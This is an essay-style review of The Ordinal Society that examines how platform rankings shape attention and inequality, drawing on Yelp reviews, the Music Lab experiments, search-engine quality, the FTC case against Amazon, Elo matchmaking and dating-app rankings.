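Ranked visibility is the distribution of attention by a platform's ordering of people, goods or posts. People looking for a restaurant on Yelp, a customer review website, seldom read the whole list, so most of their attention goes to the few places near the top. People find hotels, web pages, songs and possible partners in much the same way.

*The Ordinal Society* discusses how platforms rank sellers, content and matches only in scattered passages. The introduction covers eBay's reputation system and Google's search ranking, the sixth chapter criticizes the quality of search results, and the conclusion discusses video games. Díaz Triñanes (2024), in *A digital market for a new society*, wishes the book contained more targeted research on platforms, given how central they are to its argument.

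### Unpaid reviewers

In their 2017 article, Fourcade and Healy write more directly about reviews. They describe Yelp and Tripadvisor as advice intermediaries whose market power depends on the wisdom of the crowd, "donated pro bono" (p. 16). This is a version of the Maussian bargain in which users give their considered opinions as well as a record of their clicks.

Yelp told Nautilus, for *One Percenters Control Online Reviews*, that it ranks businesses in search results using factors including the text of reviews, the ratings and the number of reviews, but it did not publish the details. Yelp also chooses which reviews to feature. Amos, Maio and Mittal (2022) point out in *Reviews in motion* that a review displayed one day may be filtered out on another.

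Few customers write reviews, so the crowd behind a rating is also smaller and less representative than it looks. In *The disproportion of crowd wisdom*, Yu and Margolin (2021) argue that unpaid reviewing is itself a problem, because a site needs many volunteers and the status that attracts them can distort what they write. Even honest reviews help some readers more than others. According to *Beyond the Stars* (2026), an economic analysis of ratings, an average is more useful when customers have similar tastes. For example, it is a better guide to whether a hotel is clean than to whether its bar is fun.

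Reviews influence where customers spend their money. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, the economist Michael Luca estimated that an extra Yelp star raised a Seattle restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Yelp rounded average ratings to the nearest half star, so 3.24 appeared as 3 and 3.25 as 3.5, and Luca compared restaurants on either side of such thresholds. The effect came from independent restaurants, while chains, which diners already knew, gained nothing.

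*In Praise of Fake Reviews* (Slee, 2014) recounts how Botto Bistro, a restaurant near San Francisco, bought advertisements on Yelp for six months, cancelled them and, according to one of its owners, kept getting sales calls. The owners then tried to escape the competition for good ratings by campaigning to become the worst-reviewed restaurant in the area. After about 1,300 reviews, the restaurant had a one-star average. The campaign is a good example of overflow, though a new restaurant without regulars could hardly risk it.

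### How a small lead can last

A seller's rank can matter more than the size of the rating gap between sellers. Suppose a marketplace lists three sellers by rating, and the second gets half as many views as the first while the third gets one-third as many as the first. Suppose also that 2 percent of viewers buy and one buyer in ten writes a review.

| Rank | Rating | Views per month | Sales | New reviews |
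|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.81 | 6,000 | 120 | 12 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 3,000 | 60 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 2,000 | 40 | 4 |

The first seller is rated 0.01 stars above the second and gets twice as many views. The third is rated 0.9 stars below the second, a gap ninety times as large, but gets only 1,000 fewer views.

After a year at these rates, the first seller has 144 new reviews and the second has 72. If the marketplace also considers the number of reviews, as Yelp says it does, the first seller may stay on top even if the second seller's average rating becomes slightly higher. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. It is not inevitable, since a marketplace that ranked sellers only by average rating would give no bonus for extra reviews, and a mediocre seller in first place would disappoint more customers sooner.

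Raluca Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) supports the first step in this chain. The travel site Expedia had shown some customers hotels in random order, so a hotel's position did not reflect its quality. Hotels higher on the page still got more clicks. But once customers had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested whether early popularity leads to further popularity in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, many of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor either to an independent group, which saw no download counts, or to one of eight "worlds", which showed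 how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so any large differences between them had to come from visitors influencing each other.

In the first round, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid in random order, and those in the eight worlds also saw each song's download count. In the second round, 7,192 people took part, and those in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both rounds, downloads were more unequal in the eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was harder to predict how a given song would do. Ranking the songs in a column strengthened both effects.

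Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro. It came 26th in the independent group, but first in one world where people could see the counts and 40th in another. A song in the independent group's top five had only about an even chance of reaching the top five in such a world. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. But songs between those extremes could rank almost anywhere, so a high position was not proof of merit.

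In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking partway through and presented it to new visitors as real. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded less music overall. The experiment shows that whoever sets the order has a lot of power over what becomes popular, though the size of these effects may not carry over to a real marketplace, because music was free on the site and nobody's living depended on it.

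### Gaming, buying and selling position

Sellers and website owners have long tried to get that power for themselves. Early search engines matched the words in a query to the words on a page. Nextgov's *For Google, Everything Is a Popularity Contest* (2017) explains that a site could rise in the results by hiding misleading words in its pages. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, added a measure of status called PageRank, which treats a link to a page as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that have many recommendations. Fourcade and Healy sum up the principle as "the high regard of highly regarded others" (p. 268) and credit PageRank with making a much larger web navigable again (p. 25).

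Fourcade and Healy write that personalisation and automatically generated content have "severely undermined" the quality of search results (p. 215, quoted by Chorev). *Every Relevant Detail* mentions a different cause, the pressure to give advertisements good positions, and cites pages 24 and 144 of the book.

The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Anikó Hannák and colleagues found that personalisation changed about 12 percent of Google's results on average, which seems too little to ruin them, though the figure is old. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages were more heavily tailored to search engines, had more affiliate links and contained poorer text. Google's updates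 removed some of this material, but the improvement was usually temporary. The study supports the complaint about low-quality content, at least for product reviews, but one year is too short to establish a long decline.

A company that owns a ranking can also sell places in it. Amazon does this openly with sponsored listings, so the second seller in the example above could buy back the missing views. In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Their complaint alleges that Amazon filled its search results with advertisements it knew were irrelevant, because they were profitable, and favoured its own products over others it knew were better.

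The complaint also alleges that if a seller offers a lower price on another website, Amazon can push the seller's products far down the search results or remove them from the "Buy Box", the part of a product page with the buy button. The complaint says nearly 98 percent of Amazon's sales go through that box, so losing it would hurt a seller much more than a few bad reviews. Amazon denies breaking the law and says that, like any shop, it prefers not to promote offers with uncompetitive prices.

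No court has found these allegations to be true. In September 2024 Judge John Chun dismissed some of the state-law claims and let the rest of the case proceed. He was ruling on whether the allegations, if proved, could support a case. The court later moved the trial from October 2026 to February 2027.

### Finding a fair opponent

Platforms also use scores to match people with products and with each other. Fourcade and Healy were already wary of this in 2017, when they wrote that companies look for "good matches", such as a heavy drinker and a bad insurance plan (p. 17). Such a match is good mainly for the company. Many matches are good for nobody, such as the absurd product recommendations and "terrible dates" they mention (p. 25). Healy told Carroll that people who have shopped at Amazon for decades still get baffling suggestions, perhaps because the company has little interest in any one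 customer.

But in the same conversation Healy described a ranking that players find "super useful". Online multiplayer games score their players so that each one meets opponents who are neither too weak nor too strong. Coding Horror's *Slaying Mighty Dragons* describes a case where this failed. On Battle.net, the online service for *Warcraft III*, novices kept meeting experts until the company changed its matching system.

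Many such systems resemble the one that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. A player with rating A who faces an opponent with rating B has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game, the player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets how fast ratings move.

If a player rated 1600 faces one rated 1400, B − A is −200, so E = 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. With K = 20, the stronger player gains 20 × 0.24, or about 4.8 points, for a win and loses 20 × 0.76, or about 15.2, for a defeat. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If both ratings are accurate, the stronger player's gains and losses cancel out over many games.

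Elo gives little credit for an easy win, but a marketplace that ranks sellers by total sales gives the top seller full credit for sales that the top position would have brought to almost anyone. Search engineers have ways to correct for position, but a company has to choose to use them. Games also have enough opponents for everyone. A weak player matched with equals wins about half the time, as a strong one does, whereas a seller in fortieth place may get no customers.

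Even in games, the scores also serve the company. Battle.net took points from players who did not play enough games each week, which kept the ratings current and kept customers playing. Fourcade and Healy discuss TrueSkill, which Microsoft uses to rank Xbox players on public leaderboards and match them with suitable opponents. They say that ordinalization tends to bring such real-time methods "from the closed to the open world" (p. 267). A game's designers decide what counts as winning, but outside games people disagree about that, and those who lose can end up without a job or a home.

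Rankings also have defenders outside games. Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* (2026) reports David Runciman's reply to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distrusts scores. Runciman argues that scores often break the codes of insiders, the "self-serving professors, bishops and dukes" who used to decide what was good. Luca's findings on restaurants give this argument some support, since Yelp's stars helped places without a famous name.

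### Dating apps and Viljoen's question

The dating app Tinder once ranked users with an Elo-like desirability score, but said in 2019 that it no longer relied on that score. Viljoen also uses dating to illustrate the main objection to the book. Viljoen agrees that life in an ordinal society may be unbearable, but cannot tell from the book whether the problem is inequality or the rationalizing of social life, which replaces accident and mess with measured positions.

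Some people attract more romantic interest than others, online or offline, and Viljoen doubts that anyone has a right to be equally desired. So not every ranked inequality is unjust. Racial hierarchies are unjust, but they were unjust before they were built into software. If the real loss is spontaneity, Viljoen warns against nostalgia, because many older ways of ordering society badly needed reform. Lawyers need to know which harm is at issue, because a remedy for discrimination would not restore spontaneity.

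In *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets* (2018), Elizabeth Bruch and Mark Newman found inequality in popularity both between individuals and between racial groups. They applied PageRank to a month of messages between heterosexual users of a dating site in four American cities, giving more weight to messages from popular users. The most popular user, a woman in New York, received 1,504 messages. White men and Asian women ranked high, and Black women ranked low. The researchers calculated these scores themselves, so the hierarchy came from users' choices about whom to message. An app that used such scores to decide whom to show could reinforce that hierarchy.

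Viljoen also notes that dating apps sell subscriptions that make up for a low ranking. Users can then supplement their eigencapital with money, which undermines the apps' claim to put people where they belong.

*The Ordinal Society* concludes that formal equality in the market eclipses the struggle for "substantive equality" and erodes solidarity, while the resulting order seems inarguably right (p. 285). On this reading, inequality and its rationalization do harm together, because measurement makes an unequal outcome look fair and people stop trying to change it. This explains credit and insurance well, since governments could provide them more equally. It explains less about dating, where few people want the state to make outcomes more equal.

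Fourcade and Healy give the other answer in their 2025 reply to Krippner, where they say that whether a classification frees or oppresses people depends on how its makers designed it and what its users want from it. They also quote page 260 of their book, where they ask who benefits. By that test, an app that ranks people to help them meet differs from one that ranks them so that it can sell ways to skip the queue. But many rankings would pass the same test, which is hard to reconcile with the book's closing verdict that life in an ordinal society "may well be unbearable".
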